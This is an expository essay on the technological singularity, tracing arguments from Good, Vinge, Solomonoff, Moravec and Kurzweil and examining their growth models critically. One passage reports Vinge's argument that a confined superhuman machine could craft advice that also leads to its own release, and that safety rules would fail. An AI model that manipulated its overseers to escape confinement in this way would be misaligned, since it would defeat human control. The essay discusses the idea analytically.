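# The technological singularity: self-improving machines and the pressure on people to keep up

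## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology, above all artificial intelligence, advances too fast for people to foresee or control. The usual argument for it is that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it could design a better one still, its successor could do the same, and human engineers would soon fall far behind. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized the term "singularity".

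For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, internet forums and popular books. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted that academics had paid it so little attention, and guessed that its speculative flavour had put them off. The idea looks less remote now. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) points out that AI systems already help to write the code for new AI systems, and that leading companies talk of giving one system more and more of the work of building the next.

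The word "singularity" causes much of the confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature. The same writer often mixes several of them, and Sandberg noted that some critics would rather drop the term.

### Three senses of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, offered a simpler classification in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described three schools of thought and distinguished each school's fairly modest core claim from a much bolder one.

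The core claim of the **accelerating change** school is that change speeds up because new technology helps people make newer technology. The recent past is therefore a poor guide to the future, though people tend to expect about as much change as they have already lived through. The bolder version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

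Yudkowsky called the next school the **event horizon**, a term physicists use for the boundary of a black hole. In this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, through AI or devices that connect brains to computers, the future becomes different in kind and far stranger than most science fiction. The bold version, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because you can't predict what a mind smarter than yours will do. For example, to know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

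The chess example doesn't fully support that conclusion, though. A weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still be very confident that Deep Blue will win.

The **intelligence explosion** school is Good's. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's example, engineers whose brain–computer interfaces make them smarter will probably design better interfaces. His bold version compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the process starts with one improvement and each leads to an average of 1.1 more, the fiftieth round contains about 117. If the average is 0.9, the process has almost died out by then. The bold version holds that the average stays above one long enough to produce a superintelligence (an intellect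 far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) before physical limits stop the growth.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three modest claims support one another, while the three bold ones conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, even though she expects AI to overtake human intelligence before then. Her forecast contradicts the bold event-horizon claim, because she is predicting what minds smarter than hers will achieve. It also contradicts the bold explosion claim, because designers that think at the speed of transistors have no reason to keep to a timetable set by human engineers. The bold explosion and event-horizon claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, since saying that intelligence will keep climbing until it meets physical limits is itself a prediction about what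 happens after AI surpasses humans.

Evidence for one sense of "singularity" may not support another, and may even count against it. The accelerating-change school expects a long, smooth record of improvement in computer chips. But if improvement stayed equally smooth after AI systems had taken over the design work, that would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word: a loose one, meaning ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences; a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity; and a moderate one, which he prefers, meaning Good's intelligence explosion. Sandberg notes that some people also use the word for the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Yudkowsky dismissed that usage as a definition without an argument.

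Even in the explosion sense, the singularity could happen inside a single project or across the whole economy, and it could take days or generations. Chalmers adds that machines could get faster without getting smarter, or smarter without getting faster. He calls the first possibility a speed explosion. If computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

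### The shapes of growth

That last piece of arithmetic matters because much of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth is fairly modest by the standards of this subject, though people often use "exponential" for anything that grows alarmingly fast.

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, so its doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the equation and doesn't show that anything in the world follows the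 equation that far.

Doubly exponential growth lies between the two. An example is the sequence 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, in which the number of zeros doubles at every step. It eventually exceeds any exponential, but it has a finite value at every date. Its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. In the speed explosion, the doubling times shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and their sum never exceeds 2.

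S-shaped growth, which mathematicians call logistic, begins almost exactly like exponential growth and then levels off below a ceiling. The standard example is an animal population in a limited territory.

One short equation covers the exponential and the hyperbolic cases:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of whatever is growing, say the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly the current level affects the speed. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r = 2, doubling A quadruples the speed. Ord also covers the other cases. Growth is a straight line when r = 0, faster than a straight line but slower than exponential when r is between 0 and 1, and hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity, when r is above 1. Economists would call r an elasticity, the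 percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. With r = 2, a one per cent rise in A makes progress about two per cent faster.

If k = 1 and A starts at 1, the solution is e^t when r = 1, where e is about 2.718, and 1/(1 − t) when r = 2. The two curves start at the same height and with the same slope.

| Time t | Exponential, e^t | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
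| 0.5 | about 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | about 2.7 | 100 |

At t = 1, the exponential has reached only about 2.7, while the hyperbolic curve has no value because its formula becomes 1 divided by 0.

Early on, however, the two curves are hard to tell apart. At t = 0.1 the exponential stands at about 1.105 and the hyperbolic curve at about 1.111, a gap of roughly half a per cent. Someone with only that early stretch of data, and ordinary measurement errors, could not tell which curve they were on. The problem is worse when r is just above 1. With r = 1.01 the curve still goes to infinity at t = 100, which the exponential does not do at any finite time, but at t = 1 it stands at about 2.73, compared with 2.72 for the exponential.

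The remaining two shapes need slightly different equations. Replace A^r with A multiplied by its own logarithm, and the result is doubly exponential growth, as Ord shows. For the S-shaped curve, Sandberg gives a version with a ceiling K:

dA/dt = cA(K − A)

While A is tiny, the term in brackets is nearly equal to K and growth is nearly exponential. When A reaches one per cent of the ceiling, it grows only one per cent more slowly than it would under exponential growth from the same level. At half the ceiling it grows half as fast as it would under exponential growth, and from then on growth slows down. Sandberg considers such a curve because the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, and the remaining ones may get harder to find as people discover the others.

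### When a model goes to infinity

According to Sandberg, few, if any, writers think infinite progress is plausible, but the word "singularity" invites that misunderstanding. Some people therefore dismiss the whole subject because infinite knowledge and infinite computing power are impossible. Vinge did not mean infinite progress either. His conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), explain the two analogies he had in mind. One is the mathematical singularity, a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing has to become infinite. The other comes from physics, where the rules change profoundly at a singularity, so people can know less about what lies beyond it.

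A model can be badly wrong about its final moment and still be right about most of what comes earlier. Take the curve 1/(1 − t) again, and suppose that some limit in the real world takes hold when A reaches 1,000. The curve gets there at t = 0.999. Up to that point it might have described the process very well, through a thousandfold increase and 99.9 per cent of the time to the supposed singularity, and an exponential with the same start would have been hopeless. Ord defends hyperbolic models on these grounds. Nobody objects to an exponential model of a young population merely because the animals will one day run short of food, and a hyperbolic model deserves the same tolerance, provided that it fits some substantial stretch better than equally simple rivals do. (That is a real condition. A curve with a spectacular ending and no good fit to anything has not earned the defence.)

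It must still fail before the predicted date of infinity if A stands for anything that takes energy or matter to sustain. The supply of both is limited at any given date, even for a civilisation that spreads into space. Sandberg points out that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed. Exponential growth eventually overtakes that, and hyperbolic growth is faster still. Some limit on growth that was too weak to notice at first must therefore become strong. At best, the predicted date of infinity gives a time by which the process must have started to follow some other rule.

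For most purposes, the level at which an intelligence explosion would slow down matters more than whether it eventually must. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an endless explosion, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave room for machines to go far beyond human intelligence before reaching those limits. The mathematics does not guarantee that machines would get that far, because growth can stall at a level unrelated to the ultimate limits of physics.

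### Self-improvement and what slows it

The feedback in Good's argument is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work, cases where they do none, and cases where the gains soon taper off. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, so evidence that it has started is not by itself evidence that an explosion will follow.

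Superintelligence is the level that an intelligence explosion would supposedly reach. Chalmers suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. This comparison assumes that mice, people and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, and Chalmers admits that someone might reject that assumption.

The main force on the other side is diminishing returns to research. Each advance tends to take more effort than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. If doubling A doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do, but also doubles the effort that each further unit of progress takes, the two effects cancel, r is 0, and A rises in a straight line however clever the systems become. For a runaway in the hyperbolic sense, doubling A has to more than double the speed of progress, even after accounting for the harder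 problems. That is a demanding condition, and Good's argument doesn't show that it holds. Each machine could design a better successor, as he supposed, and the improvements could still arrive more and more slowly.

One question is whether self-improvement would run away once AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, or settle into slower progress. The other is what such progress would pressure people to do. Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification, raising human intellectual performance through tools, interfaces or changes to the body, might let researchers keep up as runaway self-improvement approached. Others have claimed that people in general will have to enhance themselves with drugs, training and implants, or be left behind.

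## 1958 to 1993: Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity

In May 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The account is second-hand and does not explain why progress should speed up. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the passage and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect.

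### The population curve that ran out in 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". It had nothing to do with computers. They wanted to know how a population grows when its members can talk to one another. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can cooperate and invent things, so a larger human population might cope better with its environment and grow faster per head. The three researchers wrote this as

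dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people, and a and k are constants. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that k was about 0.99. That makes the exponent about 2.01, so doubling the population slightly more than quadruples the number of people added each year. The solution, with t as the date in years, is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

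*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* rounds the exponent to 1, which gives a simple hyperbola, a constant divided by the number of years left. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026, with a stated margin of 5.5 years either way.

The curve fitted the estimates well, with a typical deviation of about 7 per cent. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the evidence available in his day, and Napoleon to within 30.

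Demographers doubted the forecast. One of them, Harold Dorn, wrote in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Another objection was that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, while the curve requires doublings in weeks and then in seconds. This is sound, but it rules out only the very end of the curve.

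Dorn was wrong about how quickly the formula would fail. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, the world's growth rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. The formula gave a rate of only about 1.6 per cent for that year, so the population exceeded the formula's predictions for decades even as its growth slowed. As late as 1987 *Science* printed an article headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Stuart Umpleby lists among the follow-ups. The population fell behind in about 1993 or a little later. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, still has it ahead in 1994.

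For the start of 2026, the formula gives about 205 billion people. On 13 November itself, Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) put the world's population at about 8.3 billion. The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error, because moving the date of infinity 5.5 years later still gives roughly 33 billion. United Nations projections now show the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

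Population stopped following the curve long before people ran out of room. Technology kept improving, but people with better contraception, schooling and jobs chose to have fewer children, so more technology no longer meant faster population growth. Someone who watched only the total population would have noticed the change about thirty years after the growth rate began to fall.

### Good's argument

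The idea that machines might overtake people predates both of these publications. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 text by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they began to think, and might take control. I. J. Good (1959) described a specific mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought this could lead to utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

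The famous version came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of that long paper is about how a brain or a machine might store meanings and recall them. The argument for an explosion takes up one paragraph, and it can be set out like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
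2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The definition requires a machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity, so one that beat everyone only at chess, or even only at physics, would not qualify. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that met the definition would also be a much better designer than people are. It's reasonable to think that it could improve on itself at least once, since people managed to design it with far less skill.

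Good's argument has a gap when the process repeats. He did not spell out the repetition, as Ord points out, or say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, and its successors gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but none scores above 120. Or suppose the gains stay large but each takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten take 1,023 years.

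Good therefore needs a premise that he never stated: each improvement makes the next at least as easy. In other words, gains in ability have to keep up with diminishing returns. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which suggests that he took this for granted. (Later writers, Yudkowsky among them, turned it into a research question about the returns on reinvested intelligence.)

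Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". None of the five steps depends on docility, so by his argument a machine that was not docile would still lead to an explosion, but without the benefits.

The condition is also odd because people would be relying on the machine itself for instructions on controlling it, and would have to trust it before they had any independent way to check what it told them. Good nevertheless opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

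### Solomonoff's equations

Good's paragraph contains no equations, but twenty years later Ray Solomonoff supplied some in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Solomonoff worked on inductive inference, which is getting machines to learn general rules from examples, and he knew how far the field had to go. Attempts to make an early program, the General Problem Solver, improve its own methods had failed. Eurisko, a later program by Douglas Lenat, did well in several fields but could not find good new methods for itself.

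Solomonoff asked what would happen if researchers built a machine about as good as a person at mathematics and computer science. Training the first one would be very expensive, but its owners could copy it cheaply by transferring the contents of its memory to another machine. Money could then buy machine researchers, which could work on making computers cheaper.

His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

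d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and their machine equivalents. It starts at 1, the size of the human community. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community.

So the community grows by the number of artificial researchers the money buys, and computers get cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff believed the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he set A at 0.1733 to match. When there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the cost halves every two years.

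Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The size of the community counts twice, as c², because more researchers make computers cheaper and cheaper computers make it possible to buy more researchers. This makes growth hyperbolic. Solomonoff calculated that c would go to infinity after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

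With R at 0.1, the community's first doubling takes about 5.3 years, and the next three take 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7 years. Each doubling takes roughly half as long as the last, much as in Chalmers's four-year speed explosion. Solomonoff's version starts more slowly because the extra researchers need funding.

He also estimated when this would happen and what it would cost. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million. If 10 million dollars were spent each year from then on, the curve would reach infinity about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s.

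Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that estimate wasn't cautious. In his equation, c passes 10 about fourteen months before the end and 100 only about six weeks before it, when the cost of computing would be halving every fortnight. A hundredfold increase on his schedule therefore requires the equation to hold almost to the last moment, when chip factories could hardly deliver the improvements it predicts.

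The model makes strong assumptions about labour, capital and physics:

- **Labour:** twice as many researchers produce twice the rate of progress, however many there are already. They never get in one another's way, and the problems never get harder in a way that would slow them down. Good's missing premise is therefore built into the second equation.
- **Capital:** the budget stays constant, the machines never wear out, and running them costs nothing.
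- **Physics:** computing can keep getting cheaper as fast as the researchers can push it, with no lower limit on the cost or on the time needed to design, make and install new hardware.

Solomonoff thought that his treatment of labour was, if anything, too pessimistic. The parts of one large machine could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to communicate by talking and writing, so a machine ten times as big might do far more than ten times as much science. He was less sure about the physics. Past improvement had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he could offer only "a faith based on performance of the past" for those not yet discovered. Ord has since argued that growth can't reach infinity in this way unless the time for one round of improvement quickly approaches zero, which Solomonoff's equations simply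 allow it to do.

He worried more about how a research community a hundred times larger would affect everyone else. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and any one of these might take a person years to understand. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. Intelligent machines might help by explaining each new technology in terms people could follow, but he wrote that people would be foolish to use a technology if the machines couldn't explain it that way.

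### Vinge's singularity

In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, Vinge argued that creating intelligences greater than human would bring a transition he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Ten years later he wrote the fuller version, the essay that quotes Ulam and Good, for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

The essay predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years and describes four ways it might come about:

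- computers could "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent beings;
- large computer networks, together with their users, could do the same;
- the connection between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman;
- biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

He suspected that intelligence amplification, through networks and interfaces, was an easier road than pure AI.

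Vinge was more confident because there were several possible routes, but the routes are not fully independent, so having several adds less assurance than it would if each could fail separately. He acknowledged that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in an annotated reprint he added that the biological route indirectly depends on it too. If hardware stopped improving, all four would suffer.

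Good had said little about life after the explosion, and Vinge tried to explain why nobody could say much. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such mental experiments at much higher speeds would take the world into a regime as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. He described this shift as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Changes that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come in the next century.

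Vinge said science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They used to be able to set their wildest inventions millions of years in the future. Now, when they tried to work out carefully where technology would lead, they found that the future became unknowable quite soon.

The comparison with evolution gives more reason to expect fast change than unpredictable change, since very fast change can still be predictable. Vinge's case for unpredictability rests more on his distinction between a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-level mind running faster, and a "strongly" superhuman one, which is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If not, people may be similarly unable to imagine a strongly superhuman mind, however long they think about it.

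He then described such minds in some detail. They would communicate at rates far beyond speech or writing. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. Ordinary ideas of the self would stop making sense, as would ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds with narrow channels between them. These predictions may be right, but they are hard to reconcile with a strict claim that nobody can predict anything beyond the singularity. In the online debate collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor took up the comparison with simpler creatures. They don't understand people, but some survive very well among them, often at human expense, because they respond correctly to the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them. People might likewise reach some simple conclusions about far greater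 minds.

That leaves a more modest version of Vinge's thesis. People could still reason about what any system needs to survive or compete, but they could not foresee what a superior mind would invent or how it would live.

Vinge also doubted that Good's machine would be docile. It would no more be humanity's tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. In response, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have time to think of helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's release. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it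 less capable, and competitors would build unrestricted machines.

Vinge expected several signs before the singularity. Sceptics about machine intelligence would get good press, at least until computers had as much raw power as a brain. Automation would then take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive part to a steadily smaller elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Radical ideas would also spread faster. Vinge said that when he began writing, it seemed easy to think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. He thought the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some settings.

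Most of these signs are weak evidence. Ordinary automation could put skilled people out of work without any intelligence explosion, and better communications alone could explain why ideas spread faster. An event that surprises even its makers also gives little warning, by definition.

Vinge was more specific about how things would look if the singularity was not coming. He accepted that the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right in arguing that computers could not have minds as people do. Computers might also be too weak. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, a minority of the participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed,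 in which case computers might be weaker than the brain by a factor of ten billion.

In that case, he wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work it required. Good's argument depends on the unstated premise that each generation of computers will help design the next enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of the job. Vinge's forecast described what would happen if that premise were false, and anyone could check it within about a decade.

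People would then have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge. Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted much the same in a 1969 book, but he wrote that the development of an intelligence beyond the human would be enough to upset his forecast.

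## 1988 to 2024: Kurzweil's accelerating change and the critics of his data

Vinge expected progress in computer hardware to level off if no singularity was coming. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of that. He had been comparing computers with brains since the 1970s, and in his 1988 book *Mind Children* he predicted when an affordable computer would have the raw power of a human brain. Kurzweil later used the same kind of evidence to argue for a general law of history, and many of his critics attacked his data.

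### Moravec's brain-sized computer

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

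The jump from retina to brain is the weakest step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. Moravec writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his own figure rose from one trillion in the 1970s, when he counted switching operations in the brain, to 10 trillion in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. It reached 100 trillion when he scaled up by volume instead.

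Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction. If he had started with a different estimate for the brain, a different fraction would have seemed just as plausible.

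Even a large error in the estimate changes the predicted date relatively little, because computing prices were falling so fast. If computing power per dollar doubles every year and the brain needs ten times the estimated amount, the date is delayed by little more than three years.

Moore's law covers only chips. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, extended the trend back to the mechanical calculators of 1900 by plotting how much computing a thousand dollars had bought, using 150 machines built up to 1997. Computing per dollar rose about a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and about a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. The doubling time then fell from two years to 18 months in the 1980s, and to one year in the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 million instructions a second and would need to improve about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, to match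 the human brain. That would take until about 2017 at one doubling a year, or until about 2027 at one every 18 months. Moravec predicted that computers would reach this level in the 2020s.

This has held up well. In 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, for about 2,000 dollars, or roughly 1,000 in 1998 money. Nvidia rates it at about 100 trillion calculations a second, which is Moravec's figure for a brain. (The comparison flatters the card, which reaches that speed only on work that it can split into thousands of parallel pieces.)

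Cheap hardware does not guarantee intelligence, but Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as AI researchers get faster machines. From 1960 to 1990 computers became far cheaper, but the money available for each research machine fell just as fast, so AI programs were stuck at about a million instructions a second. When researchers finally got faster machines in the 1990s, their programs began to recognize speech and steer vehicles along roads. The timing suggests that faster machines helped, but better methods arrived in the same years, and Moravec himself noted that programs were learning more from examples.

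### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that computing was one case of a broader acceleration in technological change. People use each technology to build the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Progress with any one method eventually levels off, but people then switch to another. Computing had gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors before integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits next. Success also attracts money, and computing had grown from a handful of projects in the 1940s into an industry with a trillion dollars of yearly revenue, so far more people were working on the next improvement.

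Kurzweil treated biological evolution and human technology as one continuous process governed by this law. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as the trend that Kurzweil believes makes the singularity inevitable.

His model of computing comes down to one equation:

dV/dt = kNV

V is the computing power a dollar buys, N is total spending on computing, and k is a constant. V grows exponentially if N stays fixed, and doubly exponentially if N grows exponentially. Kurzweil made an algebra error here. The formula he printed has the square of time in its exponent, so it grows more slowly than a double exponential. A correct solution does give the doubly exponential growth he wanted.

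Unlike Solomonoff's model, this one never reaches infinity, because cheaper computers do not lead to more researchers who make computers cheaper still. Spending grows independently of computer prices. But Kurzweil shares Solomonoff's most generous assumption, that improvements never get harder to find.

Kurzweil fitted a doubly exponential curve to 49 machines from the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. His formula gives a doubling time of about eleven months by 2025, when a thousand dollars should buy about 50 quadrillion calculations a second. Even after adjusting for inflation, the RTX 5090 graphics card falls short of that by a factor of several hundred, or by a factor of more than ten on the very low-precision arithmetic that some neural networks can use.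 Computing kept getting cheaper, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking as Kurzweil's curve predicted.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and would look like a break in history only to people who had not enhanced themselves. He accepted that matter and energy limit computing, but thought those limits would not constrain it until after the twenty-first century.

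The law also covers technical progress in general, which Kurzweil believed was doubling in speed every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil's figure was 20,000, because he thought the acceleration was itself accelerating. He estimated that the whole twentieth century had contained only 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, that the next 20 would take 14 calendar years, and that another 20 would take seven. The historian Michael Bess objected, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, that this quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. If each interval were half the last, infinite progress would arrive by 2028. If speed doubles every ten years, though, the intervals are roughly 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years, and their total grows without limit, so there is no date by which progress becomes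 infinite.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a unit for measuring a year's progress. One can count calculations per dollar, but it's much less clear how to compare the printing press with the telephone. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a related complaint in IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity*, arguing that productivity has soared since about 1750, but that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technological progress. To show acceleration in general, Kurzweil counted historic milestones instead.

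### The chart that points to now

Kurzweil called the chart "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, starting with the origin of life. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points form a fairly straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

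The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2009 that Kurzweil had picked events to suit his conclusion. The chart offers some support for this objection. Complex cells and multicellular organisms share one point, and the telephone, electricity and radio share another, but the computer and the personal computer each get their own. Combining events in the distant past and splitting them in the recent past lengthens the early gaps and shortens the later ones.

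Kurzweil had already answered this criticism in his 2005 book. He plotted 15 lists of key events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they showed much the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis had also grouped events from 13 lists into 28 milestones, with a similar result.

That is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil doctored his own list, but a weaker one to the charge of bias, because people who write such lists tend to share a bias. They know the last century in more detail than the century before it, and far more than any century of the Stone Age. If a historian chooses about as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 and from 10,000 to 100,000, the events will form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, whatever the true pace of change. The lists are also not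 fully independent, and two of the 15 were by Modis.

The political writer Kevin Drum, who agreed with most of Kurzweil's thesis, noticed another problem in 2005. The chart stopped about 30 years earlier. He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions on the scale of the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, explained in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) why Kurzweil's chart of milestones puts the singularity at the present. The horizontal axis counts back from the present, so a straight line on the chart must reach zero there. On Kurzweil's line, the gap after each milestone is very roughly half the time from that milestone to the present. If one milestone came 32 years ago, the next should have come 16 years ago, then 8, then 4, and infinitely many would have to fit in before today. Kelly pointed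 out that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity in 1800.

Franklin's chart would have looked slightly different if history really was speeding up towards a date around 2005. His gaps should still have been about a century long in 1800, so the line would have flattened near its end. But the flattening would have affected only a few of the most recent points, which are the hardest to choose fairly. The chart therefore can't be used to predict when a singularity will happen.

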